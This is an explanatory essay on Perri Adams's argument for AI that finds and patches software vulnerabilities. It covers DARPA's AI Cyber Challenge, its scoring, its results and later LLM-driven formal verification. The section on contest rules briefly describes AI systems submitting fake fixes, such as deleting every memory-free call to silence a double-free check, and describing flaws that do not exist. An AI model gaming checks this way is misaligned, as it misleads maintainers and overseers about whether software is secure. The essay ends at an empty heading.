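# Perri Adams's public case for AI that finds and patches software vulnerabilities

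## Who Perri Adams is and what she argued in 2023

Perri Adams is a computer security researcher who created the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a contest for systems that find and repair software security flaws without human help. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran the contest from 2023 to 2025. Since its launch, Adams has publicly argued that AI can help secure critical infrastructure, such as power, water, hospitals and banking, and the widely shared code inside it.

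A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to do harm. Many bugs, such as a button in the wrong corner of the screen, are not vulnerabilities. A patch is a change to the code that should remove a flaw without breaking the software. Much of the code in question is open source, which means anyone may read, use and change it. Volunteers often keep such projects going, and maintainers decide which changes go in.

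### From hacking contests to DARPA

Adams has a long history in capture-the-flag contests, in which teams of hackers break into deliberately weakened programs and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag, as proof. The best known is held at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. Her Lawfare contributor page, *Perri Adams*, lists her as a competitor in its finals in 2018 and 2020, and she later helped to organise the contest. In such finals, a team usually has to patch its own copy of a program while attacking everyone else's. AIxCC later required machines to do roughly what these players do by hand and under time pressure.

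She earned a degree in computer science at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and worked for government customers at Boeing and at the contractor Two Six Technologies. *Edge of the Art in Vulnerability Research* (Tenaglia and Adams, 2021), written while she was at Two Six, reported on the state of the field for an earlier DARPA programme, Computers and Humans Exploring Software Security (CHESS). According to DARPA's *CHESS* page, the agency started that programme because skilled hackers needed hundreds or even thousands of hours to find one vulnerability, and the amount of code was growing faster than they could work. DARPA had thus already made the complaint about scale that Adams voiced in 2023.

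Adams was a technical adviser at DARPA before she became a program manager there in June 2022, according to *Ms. Perri Adams*, a DARPA speaker biography from that year. By August 2024 she was special assistant to the agency's director, and in that role she advised officials across the government on AI and cybersecurity, according to DARPA's *Perri Adams*. Andrew Carney took over the contest. AIxCC (2025) listed her in its summer 2025 schedule of talks as a fellow of the Institute for Security, Technology, and Society at Dartmouth College. The organisers of the NDSS Symposium, an academic security conference, add that she is an adjunct professor at Johns Hopkins.

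### How a flaw becomes a patch

A program might copy a user's name into sixteen bytes of memory, one for each letter, without checking the name's length. A forty-letter name would overwrite neighbouring memory, where the program may be keeping data it needs, and this often causes a crash. An attacker who chooses the extra letters carefully can sometimes change what the program does next, and that possibility makes the bug a vulnerability.

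A person can find the flaw by reading the code. Program analysis, a family of established and mostly non-AI methods for working out how code can behave, can trace the unchecked input to the place where the program copies it. Fuzzing, a cruder method, runs the program on huge numbers of generated inputs and keeps the ones that make it fail. Reading and program analysis yield suspicions, many of them wrong, so the next step is to prove that the flaw is real. An input that triggers the flaw, such as the forty-letter name, does this and is called a proof of vulnerability. Kerley, in *ACES Phase 1 Report*, a contractor's account of the earlier DARPA programme, gave the same sequence as its aim: "discovering, proving, and patching vulnerabilities".

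A crash shows where the program failed, which may be far from the mistake that caused it. Michael Brown, who competed in AIxCC, said in Metacast's *A Conversation with Michael Brown About Designing AI Systems* that a system had to gather more information about a vulnerability after finding it, because otherwise patching was "doomed to fail".

Even the toy program can be patched badly in several ways. Enlarging the space to sixty-four bytes stops the forty-letter name from crashing the program, but a hundred-letter name still crashes it. Refusing names of exactly forty letters would pass a test that tried only that one input. Deleting the question removes the flaw but also the feature. To remove the cause, the program has to compare the length of the name with the space available every time, before copying anything. Even this check is easy to get wrong. In the programming language C, a piece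 of text ends with an extra zero byte, so sixteen bytes hold only fifteen letters. A check that allows sixteen letters leaves a one-byte overflow, which the forty-letter test will never reveal.

Testing therefore has to do more than replay the crash. It should include names of fifteen, sixteen and seventeen letters, and the project's own tests, to confirm that ordinary names still work. A maintainer then reviews the patch and releases a new version, which everyone who runs the program has to install. If the program is a component of other products, their makers must also release new versions, and users such as hospitals and water companies must install those. Until they do, their systems still contain the vulnerability, and attackers can locate it by reading the published patch.

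### The argument of August 2023

DARPA announced AIxCC on 9 August 2023 at Black Hat USA, a security conference in Las Vegas. Adams and other officials had briefed reporters the day before. Put together, her statements and the agency's come to this:

1. Software runs the services that a society depends on.
2. Much of that software is open source, and volunteers often maintain it.
3. Defenders lack tools that can secure so much code, and attackers take advantage.
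4. AI, used responsibly, could supply such tools.

Therefore automatic defence of critical software, at scale, is where the effort will do most for cybersecurity.

The premise about essential services comes from the unsigned text of the launch release rather than from Adams. In it, DARPA (2023) wrote that software underlies everything from finance to public utilities. Adams assumed this when she told reporters that the winners would have to defend "critical infrastructure code", according to Roll Call's *Defense agency holds contest for AI tools to boost cybersecurity* (2023).

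The premise about open source also comes from DARPA, which wrote that most software is open source. It cited a Linux Foundation figure that open-source code is part of roughly 80% of modern software stacks, the layers of software that make up a product. That figure doesn't show that most software is open source, because a product with one open-source component counts towards the 80% even if the rest is proprietary. The argument can still hold on the weaker claim that most products contain some open-source code, because a flaw in a component shared by thousands of products could affect all of them. Adams's own remarks on open source were about the remedy. She said, in Federal News Network's report of the call, that DARPA would ask the winners to publish their systems as open source so that both volunteers and companies could use them.

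"They don't have the tools capable of security at this scale," Adams said in Engadget's *The White House's 'AI Cyber Challenge' aims to crowdsource national security solutions*. She added that hackers had been exploiting the situation and that this was a serious risk to national security. Engadget's reporter applied the remark to federal computer systems, while DARPA made the same point about critical infrastructure in its release. Neither Adams's quoted remarks nor the release quantified the shortage of tools.

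Adams also made the case for AI herself, and she hedged it. In the release she saw "significant potential" in the AI of the past decade, "when used responsibly"; on the call she described AI as "a very promising approach". ETCentric's *White House Launches $20 Million AI Cybersecurity Challenge*, drawing on TechCrunch, describes the potential as "remarkable" but keeps the condition about responsible use. The release doesn't define responsible use, which matters for this technology because a system that proves a flaw exists also produces something an attacker might want. Anne Neuberger, then the White House's deputy national security adviser for cyber, came close to this point on the same call when she spoke of being able to "quickly exploit and fix" vulnerabilities.

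She concluded with a much broader goal, which was to have systems that would "automatically defend any kind of software from attack", including medical devices. Finding and patching flaws in code cannot fully achieve this, since attackers also steal passwords and exploit careless settings. "If successful", she said in the release, AIxCC would produce a new generation of security tools and show how AI could serve society. On the call, she said only that she hoped to see this. In August 2023 she was proposing an experiment, and she did not say or imply in these statements that AI could already do the job.

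DARPA had already started a contest in 2014 for machines that reason about flaws, write patches and deploy them on a network. In *White House Announces AI Cybersecurity Challenge*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2023) recalled that contest's 2016 event fondly, called the new contest a great idea, and noted that China had been holding such events every year since 2017. Adams added the bet on recent AI, with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI lending their models and expertise.

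Other officials made larger or different claims. The White House, in *Biden-Harris Administration Launches Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge to Protect America's Critical Software* (2023), promised help in putting the winning code to use "right away" on the country's most vital software. In Roll Call's report, an official who spoke anonymously warned that criminals and spies were themselves taking up AI. Federal News Network's reporter noted that federal agencies were already struggling to deal with a growing official list of vulnerabilities that attackers were known to be using, a difficulty that the four premises leave out. The flaws on that list have already been found, and where a patch exists, the delay is in installing it, which a better tool for finding flaws would not speed up.

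### INGOTS and the place of people

About seven weeks before the launch, DARPA had announced another programme under Adams, Intelligent Generation of Tools for Security (INGOTS), and her plan for it gave people a larger role. INGOTS dealt with chains of vulnerabilities. Phones and web browsers have layers of defence, so one vulnerability seldom gives an attacker control. Sophisticated attackers link several, using one to get in, another to gain wider privileges and perhaps another to do the damage. Publicly known chains range from two parts to more than a dozen, according to DARPA's *INGOTS* page. A flaw may therefore be much more or less useful to an attacker than it looks on its own.

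Adams concluded that developers needed help ranking flaws. In GovCIO Media's *DARPA Program Aims to Expose and Correct Unidentified Security Flaws*, she described products with millions of lines of code, whose developers faced a fast-growing pile of potential vulnerabilities from testing and manual work. At a webinar on 14 September 2023, which MeriTalk reported, she said she wanted tools that would reduce the expertise and labour needed to pick out the flaws that matter, so that nobody wasted time on ones a hacker could not use. These developers were short of attention, which is a different shortage from the one in her August argument, and a machine that only found more flaws would add to their backlog.

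When DARPA (2023) announced INGOTS in June, Adams said that "rather than develop a fully automatic process" the agency wanted a "computer-human pipeline" in which people could step in to get severe vulnerabilities fixed before an attack. In the announcement's subtitle, DARPA promised "near-full automation", which suggests a smaller role for people than Adams described.

DARPA never tested that version of INGOTS. In July 2024 it said a scientific review had led it to revise the programme's structure. It now describes the work as building, modelling and maintaining chains of exploits to evaluate how secure a complex system is, and no longer lists repair among the aims. DARPA still awarded contracts. Military Aerospace's *Leidos joins DARPA INGOTS project to use artificial intelligence (AI) to fix* (2025) reported one worth $8.8 million to Leidos, the fifth company to join. INGOTS is good evidence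 of how Adams was thinking in mid-2023, but it doesn't show whether that sort of pipeline works.

By contrast, in its launch release for AIxCC, DARPA already wrote of finding and fixing flaws "automatically", and in *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) it called the entries "autonomous systems". MeriTalk's reporter wrote "semi-automatically" in September 2023, but that was not Adams's word. Yet Adams, in MeriTalk's report of the same webinar, said that the contest's systems would "fit within the software development process". DARPA's deputy director, Rob McHenry, had made a similar point in FedScoop's *White House launches AI cyber challenge to identify and fix open-source software*.

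A system can be fully autonomous and still have a place in the development process if it works alone until it has a patch to offer and a maintainer then decides whether to accept it. Adams did not spell this out in the remark, but on this reading people move from the middle of the process to the end. This may suit open-source software better than the INGOTS plan would have, because the makers of browsers and phones can pay analysts to work within a pipeline and a volunteer project usually cannot. However, the maintainer has to judge a patch without having taken part in the reasoning behind it, and it is easy to approve a patch like the sixty-four-byte one above, which passes the obvious test.

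## How the AI Cyber Challenge tested the idea

The organisers of AIxCC had to judge patches from dozens of teams without having followed the reasoning behind them. They solved part of this problem by adding synthetic vulnerabilities, which are flaws made for the contest to resemble real ones, to widely used open-source projects such as the Linux kernel. Because the organisers knew where each of these flaws was, they could count how many a system found and how many it missed.

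### The rules

Each team built a cyber reasoning system, a program that finds and patches vulnerabilities on its own, and could not intervene once a round had begun. DARPA's *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024) sets out this sequence for the semifinal:

1. The system received a project's code, in C or Java, with one or more test harnesses, small programs that feed an input to part of the project.
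2. To claim a flaw, the system submitted a proof of vulnerability. It also had to name the change that had introduced the flaw and the type of error to expect.
3. The organisers ran the proof with error detectors switched on, and rejected the claim if the expected detector stayed silent.
4. The system could then submit a patch, but only for a flaw it had already proved.
5. The organisers applied the patch, rebuilt the project and ran their tests, some of which they had kept hidden.

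As CyberScoop's *DARPA competition shows promise of using AI to find and patch bugs* explained, language models can describe a convincing flaw that doesn't exist, and proofs guard against this. Hidden tests guard against patches like the one that refuses only forty-letter names. DARPA also threatened to disqualify teams for fake fixes. It gave the example of a program that frees the same piece of memory twice, which a system might "repair" by deleting every instruction that frees memory.

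In the semifinal, each system had four hours per project, three computers and $100 of credit for language models, according to Theori's *Winning the AIxCC Qualification Round* (2024). Theori, a security company that later came third in the final, calculated that passing the Linux kernel's code just once through the cheapest available model would have cost about $130, so teams could not simply give a model all of the code and ask it to find the bugs.

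DARPA loosened the limits for the final in summer 2025. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of model credit for about 143 hours and 53 challenges, according to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), the fullest study of the final. The winning team's leader co-wrote it, as did people who work for the company that helped to run the contest. A system had twelve hours to search a whole project, or six to examine one recent change. It could now submit a patch without a proof. However, the organisers tested each patch against every team's crashing inputs, so one team's proof could make another team's patch fail. Trail of Bits, the security company that came second, called this an "interesting game theory element" in *AIxCC finals* (2025).

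DARPA (2024) announced that finalists also had to agree to release their systems as open source before they could compete in the final or accept prizes. At the launch, Adams had spoken of asking the winners to do this. All seven finalists eventually did.

### Why patches counted for more than finds

In August 2025 Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*, summed up the scoring as "Patching is worth more than finding". DARPA had published a draft of the scoring in December 2023, when Adams was still program manager, and she gave the video announcement that went with it, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge Opens Registration, Adds $4 Million in Prizes* (2023). The draft, DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Request for Comments (RFC)* (2023), already has "a heavier emphasis on program repair", which it says would help the systems gain acceptance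 after the contest. The rule therefore dates from Adams's time in charge, and she helped to present it, though the unsigned draft doesn't show that the idea was her own.

The draft combined F, the number of flaws a system had found, with P, its total score for patches:

score = α × log(1 + F/α) + β × P

The organisers would set the constants α and β later. Because of the logarithm, each additional flaw found earns fewer points than the one before, while every good patch adds the same amount. In DARPA's example, with a maximum of 50 points, a system that found every flaw and patched none could score at most 16.6. A system that found and patched a quarter of the flaws would score higher.

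The final used simpler scoring weights. A proof that a flaw existed earned 2 points if submitted promptly, and a prompt patch earned 6. Both values fell by half as the deadline approached. A system could earn up to 4 more points by correctly reporting that a proof and a patch concerned the same flaw. So for most flaws, a system that could only find them would have earned at most 2 of the 12 possible points.

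To score well under DARPA's rules, a team needed software that could produce a crash, trace it back to its cause, write a repair and test it. If only finding flaws had counted, a team could have put nearly all its effort into fuzzing, which was already good at producing crashes. Team Atlanta, the eventual winner, built eight patching agents, programs in which a language model chooses its own next steps. Shellphish, another finalist, fuzzed each patched program for five minutes to see whether it would still fail. 42-b3yond-6ug had the second-highest score for finding flaws, but a fault in the part of its system that submitted patches left it sixth of seven.

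DARPA had learned from its earlier contest how much scoring matters. Some members of Team Atlanta who had taken part in it recalled that systems tended to score higher if they put keeping their services running ahead of fixing bugs.

A large reward for patches also tempts teams to submit doubtful ones, so DARPA multiplied each challenge's score by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of submissions that were accurate. The penalty rose slowly at first, and a system that was wrong half the time lost only about 6% of its score. Theori's system was wrong more than half the time. It lost 16.3 points and finished 8.7 behind Trail of Bits, so accuracy decided second place. A volunteer maintainer would surely be less patient with a contributor who was wrong half the time.

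In its December draft, DARPA's scoring gave a 5% bonus to patches that passed an automatic check of coding style, as a rough stand-in for whether a maintainer would accept them. DARPA dropped the bonus before the semifinal. From then on, the organisers scored patches on whether they worked in tests, without measuring whether a project would want them.

### The semifinal and Adams's thesis

Nearly 40 systems took part in the semifinal, whose results DARPA announced at DEF CON in August 2024. Together they found 22 of 59 synthetic vulnerabilities and patched 15 (11 in C and four in Java). They found flaws in all five projects and patched some in four. Team Atlanta's system also found a real flaw in SQLite, one of the most widely used database programs. Seven teams won $2 million each and advanced to the final.

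That weekend Adams told CyberScoop that the thesis of the challenge was "that AI can make a fundamental difference". AI, she said, "could be a revolutionary add-on" to existing program analysis for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. She was still describing a possibility, as in 2023, but she now specified that AI would strengthen the older methods rather than replace them. Carney was less guarded in DARPA's announcement, saying the contest had shown that AI systems could both identify and patch vulnerabilities. That is true if he meant that they could sometimes do it, but they also missed 37 of the 59 flaws.

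### The final

The results improved a great deal in a year.

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic vulnerabilities | 59 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Patched, as a share of those found | 68% | 80% |
| Average time to a patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |

When Carney announced the winners, he gave the total number of flaws as 70, which made the rates 77% found and 61% patched. DARPA later corrected the total to 63 but left the counts at 54 found and 43 patched. The smaller total probably explains why OpenSSF, the Linux Foundation's security project, later gave higher rates of over 80% found and nearly 70% patched. The corrected announcement still has an error, because it gives the share patched as 68% "of the vulnerabilities identified". The 43 patched flaws are 68% of all 63 flaws, and 80% of the 54 that the teams found.

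Most of the improvement between the rounds came from finding flaws, although DARPA had emphasized patching them. The share of flaws that teams found more than doubled, while the share of found flaws that at least one team patched rose from 68% to 80%. It is hard to say what caused either change, because between the rounds the teams gained a year of work, newer models and far larger budgets, and the rules on patches changed.

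These totals also combine the work of all the teams. Figures from Zhang and colleagues imply that the winning system proved 43 flaws, counting both synthetic and real ones, and earned credit for 31 patches. Anyone who downloads one finalist's system should expect it to find and patch fewer flaws than the teams did together, even on the contest's own challenges.

The speed and cost figures need careful reading too. The 45-minute average covers only patches that systems submitted, so it excludes flaws that no system could patch. DARPA also gave an average cost of about $152 per task. On Carney's slide this is the cost per success, and a success could be a proof, a patch, a correct verdict on somebody else's bug report, or a correct grouping of these, so the figure isn't the cost of a patch. Team Atlanta spent about $103,000 on computing and models, or roughly $3,300 for each patch that earned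 credit. Theori spent the least per credited patch, about $1,600. These sums include finding the flaws but not two years of development or a maintainer's time. They are still small beside the cost of the hundreds or thousands of skilled hours that DARPA once said it could take to find a single vulnerability.

### The real flaws

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 in August 2025, six in C and 12 in Java. The teams produced patches for 11 of the Java flaws, three of them without a proof, and for none of the C flaws. The projects' maintainers had found and fixed one of the six C flaws in parallel. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws, of which the teams had patched 12.

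A general inability to repair C code doesn't explain this, because DARPA reported similar success in both languages on the synthetic flaws. Six cases are also very few. But the two languages had different kinds of flaw. In the later list, 14 of the 15 Java flaws make a program run out of memory or the space it uses to track its own calls. Such a flaw can take down a service, which matters in a hospital, but it doesn't normally let an attacker overwrite memory as in the sixteen-byte example. Flaws that do allow this occur mostly in C programs, and some of the real C flaws were of this type. DARPA's first count therefore includes no example from the final of a system repairing a real flaw of the more dangerous kind.

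### Was AI an add-on?

Trail of Bits' system, Buttercup, follows Adams's thesis almost literally. Its designers broke the job into fixed steps and used language models only where they thought traditional tools fell short. They also avoided the most expensive reasoning models.

Buttercup looked for flaws by running fuzzers through the test harnesses. A fuzzer makes random changes to existing inputs, so it does badly when a program accepts only, say, well-formed PDFs. Buttercup therefore had a model read the code and write short Python scripts that produced suitable starting inputs. In parallel, it used another model to try to write a crashing input directly. It passed the failed attempts to the fuzzer, which might change one enough to cause a crash.

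Once Buttercup found a crash, a group of agents worked on the patch. One looked for the root cause, one fetched relevant code, one wrote the patch, and one studied failed attempts and suggested changes. Ordinary software then rebuilt the program, replayed the crashing inputs and ran the project's tests. Although the models were meant to fill gaps, Trail of Bits spent more on them (about $21,000) than on cloud computing (about $18,500).

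Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same flaws in favourable conditions, which gives a useful comparison for judging how much the models added. The fuzzer found 34 of the 63 flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C but only four of the 23 in Java. The contestants found 22 that it missed. Many of these needed an input in a strict format, or one that would pass a logical check before reaching the faulty code. A program that can read code has an obvious advantage in producing such inputs over one that makes random changes. This is good but indirect evidence that the models helped, because no team reran its system with them switched off, and the contest's logs are too patchy to show which component found which flaw.

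The final supports Adams on finding vulnerabilities, because models added a great deal to a method that already worked. Kathleen Fisher, who ran the DARPA office responsible for AIxCC, recalled in DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025) that many contestants had begun by assuming traditional program analysis would win. "Add-on" understates the models' role in patching, where they wrote the repairs and the older tools supplied clues and checked the results. Theori went further by making models central to finding flaws as well, and its system scored highest for finding them in Java.

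The ranking doesn't show which mixture is best, because reliability affected it so much. Buttercup and Theori's system both stopped working partway through the final, while Team Atlanta's kept scoring to the end. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a system using only basic techniques would have finished in the top three if it had run reliably.

### What synthetic flaws can show

The organisers knew how many flaws they had planted, so they could calculate the share that the systems found. They could not do the same for the 25 real flaws, because nobody knows how many others the systems missed. Planting new flaws also makes it harder for a model to succeed from memory. In *Our thoughts on AIxCC's competition format* (2024), Trail of Bits warned that DARPA seemed to be planning to reuse published vulnerabilities, which models had almost certainly been trained on. For the semifinal, DARPA promised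 to base fewer than a third of the flaws on existing ones. For the final, the organisers wrote most of the flaws by hand, using old ones as inspiration, and kept the choice of projects secret.

Knowing the total number of flaws doesn't make the sample representative. The organisers chose how hard the flaws would be, and they made many of those in C easy for a fuzzer to find because they wanted to use them to test patching. A few were backdoors marked with the word "flag", as in a hacking contest, and a system only had to delete them. Of the 22 flaws that the contestants found and the ordinary fuzzer did not, 15 were in challenges that pointed the system to a recent change. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) counted a vulnerability only if an input could cause a crash through one of the harnesses supplied, which could exclude a flaw that shows one patient's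 records to another without causing a crash.

So the 86% figure fairly measures how the teams did on this set of flaws, but it does not estimate the share of vulnerabilities that such systems would find in a hospital's software. The contest shows that machines can carry out the whole sequence, from search to tested patch, on large and realistic code. The teams' later results on software that nobody had prepared for them are better evidence of how often the systems would succeed elsewhere.

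### Use after the contest

DARPA set aside a further $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on important software, with up to $200,000 for each team. By the time the scheme ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 open-source and commercial projects, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The projects included Android, Linux, SQLite and Redis, a popular tool for storing data. DARPA paid out $830,000 of the money.

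This is better evidence than the contest that the technology works on ordinary code, but the results don't come from the contest systems alone. The teams proposed which projects to examine and dealt with the maintainers themselves. They also had to adapt their systems to look for real flaws, accept a wider range of inputs and write reports that people could read. Trail of Bits built an entirely new system for the software inside medical devices, which often comes without readable source code. The count of 83 doesn't show how many false reports the teams had to discard.

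Operators of critical infrastructure, which was central to Adams's case in 2023, have been slower to adopt the tools. Tyler Nighswander of Theori told Cybersecurity Dive that the company had agreements with "fewer than five" such organisations. Some did not see how the systems would fit their equipment, some thought their own staff were enough, and others wanted help but could not get permission. Trail of Bits had more success with the US health department. Its engineer Michael Brown said their project had fixed many flaws in medical devices. Carney responded to the slow uptake by saying that infrastructure suppliers build open-source components into their products, so repairing those components can help even companies that never speak to the teams.

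## The limits Adams named and the case for checking AI's work

When Adams spoke at the September 2023 webinar, the contest had not begun, and the evidence about language models came from early experiments. According to MeriTalk, she said the models had found some vulnerabilities, but "there's still significant progress needed" and "they do have limitations". The quoted remarks do not specify the limitations. She also said that DARPA would need both AI and traditional computer science, and that the difficulty was in combining them.

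In her later talks, Adams asked questions more often than she made forecasts. In August 2024, the month of the semifinal, she gave a keynote at USENIX WOOT, an academic conference on attack methods. She described two possible futures in the abstract, *AI and White Hat Hacking* (Adams, 2024). AI might revolutionise static analysis, which examines code without running it, and produce demonstration attacks on demand. Or it might help only with "well-constrained subproblems", with smaller but still worthwhile gains. Writing starting inputs for a fuzzer, as the models in Buttercup did, is one such subproblem. She thought it was too soon to say which future was coming.

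Adams was a little more definite in *Automating Your Job?*, her May 2025 keynote for the hacking conference OffensiveCon. She wrote in the abstract that researchers had begun to learn what models did well and where they struggled, but that it would "take years to fully understand" how AI would help people find and exploit vulnerabilities. That September, a month after the final, she spoke at BSides Canberra, an Australian security conference. In that talk, *AI Cats and Mice*, Adams (2025) asked how AI was changing both the way vulnerabilities enter software and the way people discover them. Her 2023 argument had presented AI only as a remedy. If models also write much of the world's code, they introduce some of the flaws that the repair tools then have to find.

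### The halting problem and state explosion

In the OffensiveCon abstract, Adams named two "fundamental realities of computer science" that bear on what AI can do, but did not say how much she thought they would limit it.

The first, the halting problem, is to decide whether any given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. If such a program, H, existed, someone could write a program D that runs H on D itself and then does the opposite of what H outputs. D would loop forever if H output "stops" and would stop if H output "runs forever", so H would be wrong about D either way.

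This also limits the search for vulnerabilities. If an overflow comes after a long calculation, the program reaches it only if the calculation stops, so a perfect tool for finding flaws would have to solve the halting problem. A language model is a program, so the theorem applies to it too.

However, Turing's proof rules out only a tool that gives a correct answer for every program. A tool could examine 100 programs, prove 70 of them safe, find a crashing input for 20 and give up on the other ten without making a mistake or contradicting the proof. A person would then have ten programs left to examine.

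Real computers also have limited memory, which makes the question answerable in principle. A program whose entire state (its memory contents and its place in the code) fits into three bits has 2³ = 8 possible states. If it takes no further input and is still running after eight steps, it must have returned to an earlier state, so it will loop forever.

The second obstacle is state explosion, which happens because every extra bit doubles the number of states. Ten bits allow 1,024 states. The sixteen bytes that held the user's name in the earlier example allow 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 10²² years to check them all.

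Program analysis gets round this by treating many states as one. Whether a name overflows the sixteen bytes depends on its length, not its letters, so there are only two cases. The program should copy names of up to fifteen letters and refuse longer ones. A tool that shows the code handles both cases correctly has covered every possible name without trying any. Large programs need far subtler groupings, and experts traditionally had to work out many of them by hand.

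### Why a checker makes an unreliable model useful

Formal verification uses this kind of reasoning to produce a machine-checked proof that code has a stated property. It was one of the subjects of a May 2026 episode of the Security Conversations podcast, *Perri Adams on Proof Engines, LLMs, and the New Era* (2026). According to the show notes, Adams and the hosts, Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade and Ryan Naraine, discussed why proof engines are "the key to effective AI". A proof engine is software that checks each step of a proof against fixed rules of logic, and it may also help construct the proof. They also discussed building security checks into the AI tools that write code.

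The notes also list the topics "why this is bigger for defense than for offense" and the idea that every bug a language model finds is a public bug. These are the programme's labels for parts of a three-way conversation, so they aren't evidence of Adams's own position.

A reliable checker can make even an unreliable model useful. Suppose a model gets a certain proof right only once in 100 attempts, and the checker never accepts a wrong one. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 300 is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, and any proof the checker accepts is valid. Now suppose the same model is paired with a checker that accepts one wrong proof in 100. Out of 100 attempts, it will accept, on average, about one good proof and one bad one, with nothing to tell them apart.

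In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) therefore called writing proofs one of the best uses for language models. He argued that a hallucinated proof does little harm because the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. Tests are less thorough. They will pass the sixty-four-byte patch from the earlier example if none of them tries a hundred-letter name, whereas a proof has to cover names of every length.

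This also gives one reason to think that proofs favour defenders, as was argued on the podcast. An attacker needs only one working exploit and can check it by running it, but a defender wants to know that none exists, which no number of test runs can establish.

In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) applied the method to new code. AI agents wrote security software, including encryption and a chat client, in SPARK, a programming language designed for verification. A prover then confirmed 49,280 proof obligations, the small claims it divides the work into. For selected cryptographic components, the proofs show that the code computes the right result. For everything else, they show only that the code will not fail with a run-time error, a much weaker property.

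### What a proof leaves open

A program can run without errors and still be insecure. "The program never writes outside the sixteen bytes" is a useful property of the name program, but it is incomplete, because it also holds for a version that no longer asks for a name and for one that shows each user's name to the next user. A property can also be wrong. If somebody specifies that the program may copy up to sixteen letters, forgetting the extra zero byte, a model could write a valid proof that code with a one-byte overflow meets the specification.

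Leaking one user's name to another would be a logic bug, a flaw that breaks an implicit rule about how the software should behave. Such bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using language models to look for them, and the simplest methods worked best. A model can therefore help find logic bugs without a proof engine, but a proof engine can't check software against a rule until somebody writes the rule down.

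As proofs become easier to produce, more of the difficulty lies in stating the right property to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, made this argument about an experiment by Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Cherny had a model describe an existing software kit in formal terms, which led to 16 proposed code changes that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus accepted that the bugs were real but denied that such a run can show the code is correct. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells this expertise, but their point holds regardless.

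### Proofs for 123 libraries

A much larger test came in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Formal verification had "historically required years of expert effort". This project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

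The libraries were all in OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source projects, so they already had test harnesses like those in the contest. Anthropic and Theorem turned 239 of these harnesses into claims that, for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program would exit normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. Claude wrote the proofs, and the core of Rocq, an established proof checker, accepted or rejected them.

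The number of possible inputs below that size has more than 150 million digits. No fuzzer could try more than a tiny fraction of them, but each proof covers them all. These proofs are the strongest practical answer so far to the worry about state explosion. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives a proof length of about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Rocq checks the proofs, so nobody has to read them.

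According to OpenNET, Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and wrote fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads the XML data format. It makes sense that writing proofs would uncover bugs, since nobody can prove that a program never crashes if some input crashes it. But where Claude had to change the code first, the proof applies to the corrected version, not the one already in use.

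The project supports the advice Adams gave in 2023. The harnesses and the proof checker came from older computer science, and the model did work that had been too expensive. But the proofs for the 123 verified libraries cover only the parts that the harnesses reach, and EconoTimes noted that they don't show the libraries are free of other bugs. Anthropic also published specifications for programs that Claude had failed to prove, so the 123 are the successes from a longer list.

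The proofs also use a simplified model of a computer. It has a RISC-V processor, an open design that is easier to model than most, and runs each program as a single thread with a fixed amount of memory. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that "most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM", the designs in ordinary PCs and phones. Leip's team, at the security company Zellic, has proved a security property of a complete program for x86, where the standard code is more intricate. The routine that compares two pieces of text takes 316 instructions on x86 and 14 on RISC-V. The team's proof assumes one specific processor and allows the program to crash during startup.

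Both teams analysed compiled programs rather than source code, so they did not have to trust the compiler to translate the code correctly. They still had to trust that their descriptions of the processor and of Linux were accurate. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, pointed out that even famous verified systems have had bugs, and proposed that people state which properties they have proved instead of calling software "formally verified".

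### DARPA's larger claim

Rob McHenry, then DARPA's acting director, had promised much more in April 2025. He said at the RSAC security conference that language models combined with formal methods could "virtually eliminate software vulnerabilities" in the systems underlying critical infrastructure, according to CyberScoop's *DARPA believes AI Cyber Challenge could upend patching* (2025). He said the industry had come to accept an endless cycle of flaws and patches, but that technology had made this unnecessary.

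The following month Adams, who had left DARPA, wrote that it would take years to understand what AI would do to the field. The two statements don't quite conflict, because McHenry was talking about what defenders could build and Adams about the skills of people who break software. McHenry did go well beyond the evidence of the time. He cited the semifinal, but its organisers had judged patches with tests, so the results provide almost no evidence about formal proofs.

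The 123-library project supports him better, because it makes it plausible that memory errors, a large and dangerous class of flaws, could become rare in code that someone has proved. But "software vulnerabilities" also include logic bugs, which proofs can't eliminate until someone has stated the rules those bugs break. Other speakers on McHenry's panel named further obstacles that proofs don't remove, including regulation, legal liability and the difficulty of updating many kinds of equipment.

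### Which of her cautions still hold

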